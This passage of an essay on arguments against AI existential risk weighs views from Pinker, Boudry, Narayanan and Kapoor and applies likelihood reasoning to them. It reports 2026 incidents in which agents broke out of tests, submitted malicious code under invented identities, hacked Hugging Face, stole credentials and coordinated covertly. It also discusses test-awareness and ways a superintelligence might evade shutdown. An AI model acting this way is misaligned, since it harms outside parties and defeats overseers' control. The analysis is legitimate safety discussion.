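His point about experiment is harder to answer. MIRI uses Go as part of its argument that there is no ceiling at the human level. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the best. But a Go program can play against itself millions of times and can tell immediately from the rules who has won. Mathematics is similar because a computer can check a proof. In medicine, a researcher has to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait.

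Intelligence may also have diminishing returns, a subject Hanania discussed with Pinker by email in *pinker on alignment and intelligence*. Weather forecasting illustrates how this could work. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, making the measurements ten times as accurate keeps the forecast useful for about 6.6 days longer (2 × log₂10). Another tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days, so a system a hundred times better than ours at measuring the atmosphere would gain less than two weeks.

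Progress in 2026 has greatly weakened the claim that AI would stall at reasoning tasks that people find difficult. It has done much less to weaken the claim that learning about the physical world takes time, because the progress came mainly in mathematics and software, where an AI system can most easily check its own work. How reassuring that is depends on which abilities are dangerous. Designing a new pathogen needs a laboratory, but a system can practise hacking by trying an attack on a copy of the target software and seeing at once whether it worked.

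### The desire for power may come from evolution

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that being clever is different from wanting something. He argued that human intelligence comes with a desire for status and dominance because it developed through natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers build AI systems for a purpose, and he saw no reason why a system good at finding means to an end should also want to rule. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) is an interview with Kaplan about the rogue-agent incidents of 2026. Kaplan draws the same conclusion as Pinker, and has written that a superintelligent AI would just "sit there waiting for some input from us".

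In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes two things that people call goals. An evolved creature has drives that it carries from one situation to the next, a sense of self, and a strong impulse to preserve that self. A digital system has a narrow, task-specific target and no self to preserve. Boudry thinks most stories of AI domination start with the second kind of goal and quietly replace it with the first.

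Boudry applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings imitate something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the deception benefits its genes, because moths with better disguises leave more offspring. Boudry argues that when a language model produces a false statement, the model's future doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. In his view, the model has learned the appearance of deception from its training data, as it might learn to profess undying love. He accepts that the appearance alone can be worrying enough.

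The usual reply is the instrumental convergence thesis, which does not require a system to want power for its own sake. In AI 2027, the system neither hates humans nor wants to rule them. It builds factories and solar panels around them for about three months and then finds them "too much of an impediment", in the scenario's words as quoted by Pinker. Pinker's point about evolution does not answer this, because the thesis was meant to apply to systems that never evolved.

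Boudry's argument does bear on it, because a system will remove obstacles to a goal only if the goal lasts long enough and covers enough of what the system does. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who describes modern AI products as loose collections of models. The software calls up dozens of them for brief tasks, and no single entity persists between tasks. Séb Krier of Google similarly criticised the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, for assuming that capable AI must come as "a unitary entity with drives of its own". The group answered that people inside the AI companies talk about AI systems' motivations all the time because doing so is "useful and predictive". That is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the systems have lasting goals. A chess player can predict Stockfish's moves by supposing that it wants to win, even though it wants nothing after the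 game.

One of Boudry's readers objects that an AI system has already behaved in the way he rules out. By the reader's account, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stole credentials and kept moving their operations to avoid detection, all without human help. The reader calls this "functional self-preservation". The agents may instead have been pursuing a task and treating security measures as obstacles to it. Boudry could accept that explanation and still maintain that they had no drive to survive once the task was over. He would find it harder to maintain that the targets of digital systems are always "circumscribed", because the target the agents were given did not include breaking into Hugging Face.

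The danger depends a good deal on whether training an AI system is more like natural selection or more like breeding dogs. Boudry thinks it is more like breeding dogs, because developers decide which systems survive and keep the docile ones. He concedes that developers increasingly select systems by their behaviour without understanding what happens inside, and that this carries some risk, but he points out that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years. Unlike a puppy, however, an AI system might behave well *because* it understood that its developers were choosing which systems to keep.

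Boudry says he would worry if AI systems began copying themselves outside anyone's control, because natural selection would then act on them and, over enough generations, could produce real drives for self-preservation. He therefore supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He adds that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, and that arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. But a parasite needs its host, so the parasite comparison is reassuring only while AI needs people.

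Kaplan's version of the argument is weaker now that companies sell agents, because his picture of a machine waiting for input fits a chatbot better. Boudry's narrower claim has held up better, because an agent can overstep the limits of one task without carrying a goal nobody assigned it into the next. The most important question is whether agents will develop goals that outlast their tasks as companies give them longer and more open-ended work.

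### AI may spread through society slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares it with electricity and the internet, which were both "normal" in their sense. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A new AI method changes the world only after somebody has turned it into useful products and organisations have learned to work with them.
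2. Those later stages move at the speed of people and institutions, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.
3. A system will therefore have to prove itself in less important work before anybody gives it serious power.
4. This leaves time for ordinary safeguards, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system can access.

Electricity took nearly forty years to raise productivity much, partly because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and workforce to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but, in hospitals, missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious.

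Their third step responds to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including our bodies, into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible. They argue that a system that misunderstood instructions so badly would fail at much smaller jobs, so nobody would put it in charge of a factory, let alone the world's resources.

This argument works well against a system that is obviously bad at following instructions, but less well against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive system could pass every low-stakes test. It also assumes that people will wait for proof. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that people will hand over power to AI themselves. Robbins sides with Pinker on this point and accuses Alexander of having "a low view of human nature". But a company that sees its rivals saving money with AI managers may not wait for forty years of evidence.

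Slow adoption protects an organisation from its own AI systems, but the incidents of 2026 also show that it can still be harmed by somebody else's. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses a case in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. A health service that bought no AI at all could still suffer such a break-in if its computers were connected to the internet. Criminals can also adopt a new tool without waiting for a safety review.

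AI can speed up AI research without first spreading through the whole economy. That research happens in a few companies that build the tools and can use them the same day, and Amodei's account of 2026 describes AI as already playing a large part in it. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore now a weak reason to expect slow progress in AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is still a good reason to doubt some timetables. In AI 2027, an AI system covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels in about three months, whereas electrification took decades. Defenders of such scenarios answer that robots could design and build factories without waiting for people to reorganise. That may be true, but somebody has to build the first robots in factories that people own, under existing planning laws and with existing supplies of steel. Better software in 2026 did not remove those delays. Narayanan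 and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against catastrophes that require AI to run the physical economy than against those that require only computers.

### People will have chances to intervene

Pinker once wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat this as the shortest version of a common argument, and reconstruct it with explicit premises. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, it would have to get past several checkpoints:

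- People decide whether to build it.
- They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
- They decide whether to automate the economy fully.
- They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction or the means to make biological weapons.
- They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

One argument is that people could intervene at each checkpoint and so prevent the catastrophe. Blake Richards and three co-authors made a detailed case of this kind in 2023, arguing that a superintelligence would depend on us for energy and computer chips. It would therefore want to preserve us, they wrote, as we preserve the plants that produce our oxygen, unless the economy became fully automated. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers. By 2023 he was describing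 AI as an existential risk himself, though mainly because people could misuse it.

The conclusion is about what people are able to do, so someone who thinks disaster is likely can accept the whole argument and still expect people to fail to act. Showing that the probability is low also requires knowing how often the checkpoints would fail and whether they would fail together. If each of five checkpoints independently had a 50% chance of stopping a threat, only about 3% of threats would get through (0.5⁵). But if the checkpoints always failed together because of a shared cause, such as a race between companies, 50% would get through, and adding more checkpoints with the same weakness would not lower that figure.

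Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists offer little protection. It could earn money on financial markets, win people over with persuasive content, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. It could also embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. They say Schmidt underestimates how hard it would be to notice the threat and turn the system off.

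Their reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, including planning and manipulation. They infer that such a system would probably find a way round each barrier. Pinker disputes that such a system is possible, so he has little reason to accept the inference. Some barriers are also physical. Even a system that can steal a password in seconds cannot make advanced chips without factories, specialised machines and a supply chain that spans several countries. According to Robbins, Pinker regards AI's dependence on chips and electricity made by people as insurance against an apocalypse.

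An AI system's dependence on human workers protects people better against extinction than against disempowerment. A government can depend completely on its farmers and still oppress them, and an AI system that needed human workers might control them rather than kill them. It might also wait before attacking. The system in AI 2027 waits until people think alignment has been solved, and it cures most diseases and ends poverty before it attacks. Dependence on humans is therefore a reason to expect a delay, during which people could notice what was happening or make themselves less necessary.

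Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before development more promising, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to prevent anyone from building it. Recognition is difficult because AI models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and methods for looking inside them can produce plausible but wrong explanations. On cooperation, Swoboda and colleagues cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development, which no leading company joined.

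Faster progress in 2026 has made danger harder to recognise, because it leaves less time between generations of models. Cooperation looks a little more likely than it did when Swoboda and colleagues wrote, because the responses to Amodei's call for slower development have been favourable. Those responses are not binding, but they go further than what the companies offered in 2023.

### Human frailty

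Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument that the real problem is people. On this view AI becomes seriously dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, greed, ignorance or believing the hype. Designers are careless about data, users trust a system too much, and regulators protect their own interests. Their reconstruction has four premises:

1. AI poses an existential risk only where there is human frailty.
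2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. If people can reduce the risk in this way and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Korman's reading of the Medicare breach is similar. He thinks the real danger from AI is mundane, and that AI companies' fixation on "a coming machine god" makes it worse. Security specialists knew how to restrict access and contain untrusted software long before ChatGPT, and many of those measures work whatever the intruder's motives.

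The first premise, that bad outcomes come from human frailty, may be false. Several groups of researchers could each behave responsibly and still publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. But if every bad outcome counts as human frailty, the premise is true by definition and gives no guidance, because "fix human frailty" would mean little more than "prevent mistakes".

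The last premise is weaker still. To know which human failings matter most, people may have to study the extreme scenarios that, according to the argument, they should neglect. A hospital has good reasons to train its staff well regardless of fires, but to prepare for a fire it also has to think about fires. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may get only one chance to deal with a superintelligence, while most safety practices grew out of repeated failures. They also doubt that we can overcome our limitations enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, which is a reason to doubt a plan that relies on human judgement.

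A more modest version of the argument still holds. Better security, more careful deployment and competent regulators would reduce many of the risks from AI, whether or not superintelligence is coming. This fits the incidents of 2026, in which the agents did their damage through ordinary computer networks, but the argument doesn't show that such measures would be enough. The same paper finds little support for another popular complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

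### Three kinds of sceptic

People who think the danger is small have different reasons. Some doubt AI's capability. Marcus, for example, accepts that AI does real harm now but thinks superintelligence is still some way off. Boudry and Kaplan mainly doubt that a capable system would have bad goals. Narayanan and Kapoor rely largely on safeguards and the slowness of institutions to limit the danger. Pinker draws on all three kinds of doubt, so his position is hard to refute with a single piece of evidence.

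These sceptics can give the same probability of catastrophe and still react very differently to the same news. In the illustration below, catastrophe happens only if AI becomes capable enough, its goals are dangerous, and safeguards fail. Each percentage assumes that the earlier conditions are met.

| Sceptic | Capable enough | Dangerous goals | Safeguards fail | Risk | Risk if capability becomes certain |
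|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts capability | 10% | 80% | 80% | 6.4% | 64% |
| Doubts bad goals | 80% | 10% | 80% | 6.4% | 8% |
| Trusts safeguards | 80% | 80% | 10% | 6.4% | 8% |

All three begin at 6.4%. If AI then becomes clearly capable enough, the person who doubted capability should become very worried, while the other two should hardly change their estimates, because they already expected most of the progress. For the same reason, AI's achievements in mathematics are a poor reply to Boudry, though a good one to someone who thought AI would never reason well.

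Someone who doubts AI's capability would have reason to reconsider if AI succeeded at work where it cannot check its own answers, such as directing laboratory research or running a large organisation through unexpected trouble. Boudry's view would be harder to defend if researchers found systems that kept pursuing, across different tasks, an aim nobody had given them, even when it made them worse at their assigned work. The strongest evidence against trusting safeguards would be a case in which competent people saw a serious problem coming and still could not contain it, or chose to deploy the system anyway. An attack that succeeded because somebody neglected routine security would be weaker evidence, since better precautions might have stopped it.

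Only the last of these positions gives much reason to worry less about misuse, because people can misuse an AI system that is neither superintelligent nor pursuing bad goals of its own. Someone who rejects the idea of a power-seeking AI still has to decide how far to trust the safeguards meant to keep dangerous tools from people who would do harm with them.

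## Evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened

An AI catastrophe has never happened, so nobody can estimate the risk of one by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires. There can still be evidence about the risk, just as engineers can find cracks in a bridge that has never fallen.

### The likelihood test

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The strength of the support depends on how many times more likely it is, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Suppose an AI system misbehaves in a test, and the chance of this was 30% if the danger is real and 10% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3. If the chance was 30% in both cases, the ratio is 1, and even alarming misbehavior is no evidence about the danger.

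To work out a new credence, you convert the old one to odds, multiply by the ratio, here 3, and convert the result back to a percentage. A person who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become 3 to 99, or about 3%. A person who starts at 30% has odds of 30 to 70, which become 90 to 70, or about 56%. Neither has made a mistake, but one still thinks the danger very unlikely and the other now thinks it more likely than not. The gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to about 53.

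This is what happens if they go on seeing evidence of the same strength:

| Pieces of evidence | Person who starts at 1% | Person who starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 56% |
| 2 | 8% | 79% |
| 3 | 21% | 92% |
| 4 | 45% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 99% |

Enough shared evidence would bring people with different starting views into agreement, but each piece has to add something new. Five articles about one incident count as one piece. The hypothesis also has to be specific. "AI is dangerous" combines several claims, and an observation can be strong evidence for one of them and no evidence for another.

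### Evidence about capability

In 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that mathematicians chose in 2000 as some of the hardest in their field. These results would have been very unlikely if AI were going to stall below the best humans at reasoning, so they are strong evidence that it will not. They provide almost no evidence about whether a capable system would seek power, because an obedient AI could have found the same proofs.

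They can still raise a person's overall estimate of the risk. As Carlsmith argues in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, more capability means more capability to do dangerous things, other things being equal.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, gaining about 29 points a year on a combined set of tests instead of 15. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speedup, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that AI was now responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It also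 judged that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but left the evidence for this out of the public version of its report.

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1 + 80% of 0.9). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

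All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

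Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single source for their forecast, so a reader who updates on the report and then again on the forecast counts the same evidence twice. Their methods gave central dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, but the methods are not independent of each other, because several extrapolate from the same recent progress at Anthropic.

A result that was very unlikely under a model counts against that model and in favour of any view under which it was likelier. A view that gave this speed-up a 20% chance becomes at least five times as probable relative to the old model. But this depends on the measurement, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were only a factor of 1.3. If AI accounted for half of that increase, it would have contributed a factor of 1.15, which would leave little to explain. The update also concerns how soon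 very capable AI will arrive, rather than what it will do. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, but a rise in test scores is evidence only that companies may have less time to get on track.

### Evidence about behaviour

Evidence about what AI systems will do comes mainly from watching them, and two incidents in July 2026 have dominated the discussion.

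One incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, during a test of how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

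Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safety filters that protect the public versions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because an agent sometimes overstepped even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

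In August, AISI could not tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. This matters for the likelihood test because an attack by a model that sincerely thought everyone involved was simulated would be weak evidence about how it treats real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) presented a follow-up study in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions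 a simulation.

Newer models behaved better in tests. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The good results cannot settle the matter, because a model would do well if it had become either safer or better at recognising tests.

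The other incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, was much larger. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with some safeguards loosened. On 11 July, its agents tried to get the hidden answers to the test. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported soon afterwards, in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the known damage was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets.

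METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that around 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists the warnings that OpenAI missed. One team noticed the message board in late May, another found evidence of it on 27 June, and the board's failure set off a security alert on 5 July. After the break-in, OpenAI needed another week to work out what was happening. METR's three investigators had only six days, relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and could not examine the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents.

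Many AI safety researchers see the incident as a failure of alignment and expect worse ones as agents learn to reason covertly. Most security specialists see a company that neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a middle position: known methods would have prevented the attack, but controlling more capable agents remains unsolved. OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue, but its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". In August, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company still thought its problem was "mostly prosaic".

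People also disagree about whether to call the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had been given a task and had cheated at it. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to the word because it draws investigators' attention away from management's decisions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further and described a series of "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. Marcus criticised this language in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), as did the neuroscientist Anil Seth, though Seth agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things".

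*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) takes the incident as a sign of AI's limits. It argues that a truly general intelligence would notice that a plan had become absurd and question the instruction, while a language model just continues the story it has been given. This may be right about the cause, but it isn't very reassuring, because a system that cannot question its instructions can still break into a company. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) cites the self-copying program that a student released in 1988, which had no mind and infected some 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, within a day.

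Separating the hypotheses reduces much of this disagreement. The July incidents are strong evidence that current training produces agents that will break rules to finish a task, because such incidents would be fairly likely if it does and very unlikely if it doesn't. They are weak evidence that agents have aims that outlast a task, since the task alone could explain them. They also give some support to the claim that companies will fail to contain their agents, though that support would be stronger if OpenAI had taken every known precaution and failed anyway.

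The incidents are also relevant to whether other AI agents would oppose a takeover or collude in it, a question on which Kraus disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. At OpenAI about 1,200 agents cooperated, and in AISI's test one agent left public offers of help that later agents found and used. But these agents were working on the same challenge, and nearly all of OpenAI's ran on the same model. Cooperation between agents with different owners and conflicting tasks would be better evidence of the collusion Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

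### The absence of disaster so far

Hundreds of millions of people have used AI for years without a catastrophe. How strongly this suggests that AI is safe depends on what worried people were predicting. Suppose one view is that AI carried a 10% chance of catastrophe in each of the last three years, and the other is that AI is harmless. Three years without a catastrophe had a 73% chance (0.9³) under the first view and were certain under the second. Someone who was evenly divided between the two should now give the first view a 42% chance instead of 50%.

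Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to begin when it becomes capable of overpowering people. As Carlsmith put it, "the story was never that these models would destroy the world". Until AI has that capability, the worried and the optimists both expect no takeover, so the absence of one is hardly evidence for either side (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, found present systems incapable of causing a loss of control. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This is reassuring about the present, but it also means that the lack of a takeover so far cannot be evidence of good intentions, because systems with bad intentions would have been unable to take over either.

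Since February, agents have made some progress down that list. They broke into real systems in July, and at OpenAI they did so weeks after staff first noticed the message board. But the agents in AISI's test did not prevent a shutdown, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The absence of *smaller* disasters could be more informative, because a gradual rise in danger should produce warnings before a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan think such warnings are appearing. They point out that agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. That counts against the idea that the first visible failure would be fatal. But people hear only about the failures that somebody detects, and failures are easiest to detect when agents are bad at hiding them.

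It is hard to say how common such failures are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million of the company's transcripts, which found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet during tests. This count is a poor guide to how often models attack when they can, because most of the transcripts probably gave them no opportunity to attack anyone. In AISI's test, which did provide an opportunity, the rate for Mythos 5 was about one run in five. Anthropic also did not find one of its four cases, which dated from January, until August.

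### Could anything refute the worry?

By the likelihood test, if misbehaviour in tests is evidence that AI is dangerous, good behaviour cannot also be evidence of danger on the grounds that the AI is hiding its intentions. In the earlier example, misbehaviour had a 30% chance if the danger was real and a 10% chance if it was not, so good behaviour had a 70% chance and a 90% chance. Someone who starts out 30% confident that the danger is real would rise to 56% after seeing misbehaviour, and has to fall to 25% after seeing good behaviour. The fall is smaller than the rise because good behaviour was likely either way. Anyone who insists that a truly dangerous system would always pass its tests has to accept that Mythos 5 is not such a system, because it did not always pass.

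Carlsmith has said he could end up less worried overall if rising capability came with great progress in understanding and controlling AI systems, and if people refuted the old arguments for concern. He did not think this was happening. Forecasts with dates are easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised this figure to 75%. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher or a deliberate slowdown, the AI Futures Project's November forecast will have been wrong.

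Such a failure would refute a timetable but would not settle whether the same danger could arrive later. Predictions of the danger itself are harder to test. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6–12 months. If a year passes safely, that is stronger evidence against a confident prediction of disaster than against a tentative one. Suppose somebody had put the chance of a takeover that year at 20%. They gave a safe year an 80% chance, so the outcome favors a critic who was certain of safety by only 1.25 to 1. If they had put the chance of a takeover at 95%, it would favor the critic by 20 to 1.

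Two critics, Kapoor and Narayanan, have partly changed their minds. They now say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, before deploying them. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. They still reject the assumption that an out-of-control agent is inherently catastrophic, and they want people to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and defend against each one.

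Others have described events they do not expect, so they can check whether those events happen. Ronacher accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic can be unaware of what their systems are doing, yet he does not expect extinction even if nobody slows down. He thinks we are nowhere near a world in which an agent breaks into computing infrastructure and copies itself there to survive. Boudry, too, would worry if AI systems copied themselves outside anyone's control. If an agent did this without being told to, both would have reason to reconsider.

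### Predictable updating

Carlsmith noticed that he and others become more worried about AI after trying a new system. That makes sense if the system is better than they expected. If it is about as good as they expected, their earlier level of worry should already have reflected it. So someone who expects to be more worried after the next model should ask why they are not more worried now.

A consistent person's credence today equals the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose your credence is 1% and you think there is a 20% chance that it will one day be 10%. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 2%, so your credence should already be at least 2%. In general, the chance that your credence will ever grow X times is at most one in X. Someone at 1% has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10%, and someone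 at one in a million has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching one in a thousand.

A sceptic can use this as a check. Carlsmith's example was a future model, "GPT-7 or something", that could solve Millennium Prize problems. Suppose a sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% but would have raised it to 1% on seeing such a model. To be consistent, they had to think the chance of seeing one was at most 1%. AI has now solved such problems, so anyone who said this would alarm them has to become more worried or explain what was wrong with their earlier reasoning.

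The rule also applies in the other direction, so a person at 90% who expects to relax after two more quiet years should relax a little now. It applies to forecasters too. The AI Futures Project issued updates in April, August and November 2026, and each brought its dates closer. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's central estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The August change was slight, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, felt somewhat more confident than before. Three moves in the same direction do not prove a mistake, since they would happen a quarter of the time if earlier and later dates were equally likely. But if the group already expects its next update to bring the dates closer again, it should bring them closer now.

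Carlsmith thinks people fall into this pattern because an argument they accept can still feel unreal. He and a colleague once built a model of AI progress that included a "wake-up", when the world would suddenly take notice. When ChatGPT appeared and something like this happened, he was struck by how real it felt, even though he had predicted it. He now gives less weight to the feeling that an argument is unreal, and recommends picturing a future system in concrete detail before it arrives.

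He also warns against applying the rule too mechanically, because people are far less consistent than the mathematics requires. For example, you might expect the next model to frighten you just because it will have a more lifelike voice. A lifelike voice is no more likely if AI is dangerous than if it is safe, so you should plan to discount that fear and leave your credence unchanged.

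## What a probability of doom means

The rules for updating a credence apply to any number between 0 and 1, wherever it came from. We can use them to show that someone's numbers are inconsistent, but not whether the starting number was sensible. In autumn 2026, much of the public argument about AI risk was about that starting number. People wanted to know what someone who says "10%" is reporting, and whether it deserves the same attention as a 10% chance of rain.

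### Frequencies, models and credences

Some probabilities are frequencies, meaning the share of past cases in which something happened. In 1662 John Graunt calculated from London's parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. As Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out, anyone could check this figure by repeating the calculation with the same records.

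Other probabilities come from a tested model. Tomorrow happens only once, so forecasters can't calculate its chance of rain by counting. They use a model based on the physics of the atmosphere and a long record of past weather, and they find out the next day whether it rained. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which the model gave a 70% chance, people have good reason to trust it.

A person can hold a credence without a record or a model. A detective might be 80% confident that a suspect is guilty, even though the suspect either did it or didn't.

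A stated p(doom) is a credence, because there are no past cases to count and nobody has a model of extinction that has passed a test like the weather forecaster's. Axios wrote that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds". Measurements can inform a credence, as METR's figures on the speed of AI progress informed the AI Futures Project. A person can also use a formula to reach one, but if its inputs are credences, the result is a credence too.

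### The case for giving a number

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" but still preferred them to phrases like "significant risk". When two people call a risk significant, one may mean 2% and the other 40%, and they may not discover that they disagree until somebody asks for a figure. Gold (2026) criticizes the use of such numbers in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, but accepts that credences can help people compare beliefs and revise them when new information arrives.

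A probability can also help people decide what to do. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of a catastrophe but do 1% as much harm as the catastrophe would. It is worth taking if the risk is above 2%, because halving a 2% risk prevents, on average, 1% of the catastrophe's harm. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% should both support the precaution, while someone who puts it at 0.5% should oppose it. The decision depends on whether the risk is closer to 5% or to 0.5%, not on whether 5% or 6% is the better estimate.

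Someone who declines to give a number still has to choose. Carlsmith observes that our actions often amount to bets about the future even when we make no explicit forecast. A government that turned down the precaution would be acting as if the risk were below 2%, even if no official had estimated it.

### The case against

Some of the people who give these numbers have little faith in them. In a public interview, Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%, but added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. He told the BBC that 10% was not unreasonable, but also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford notes. When another interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", according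 to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

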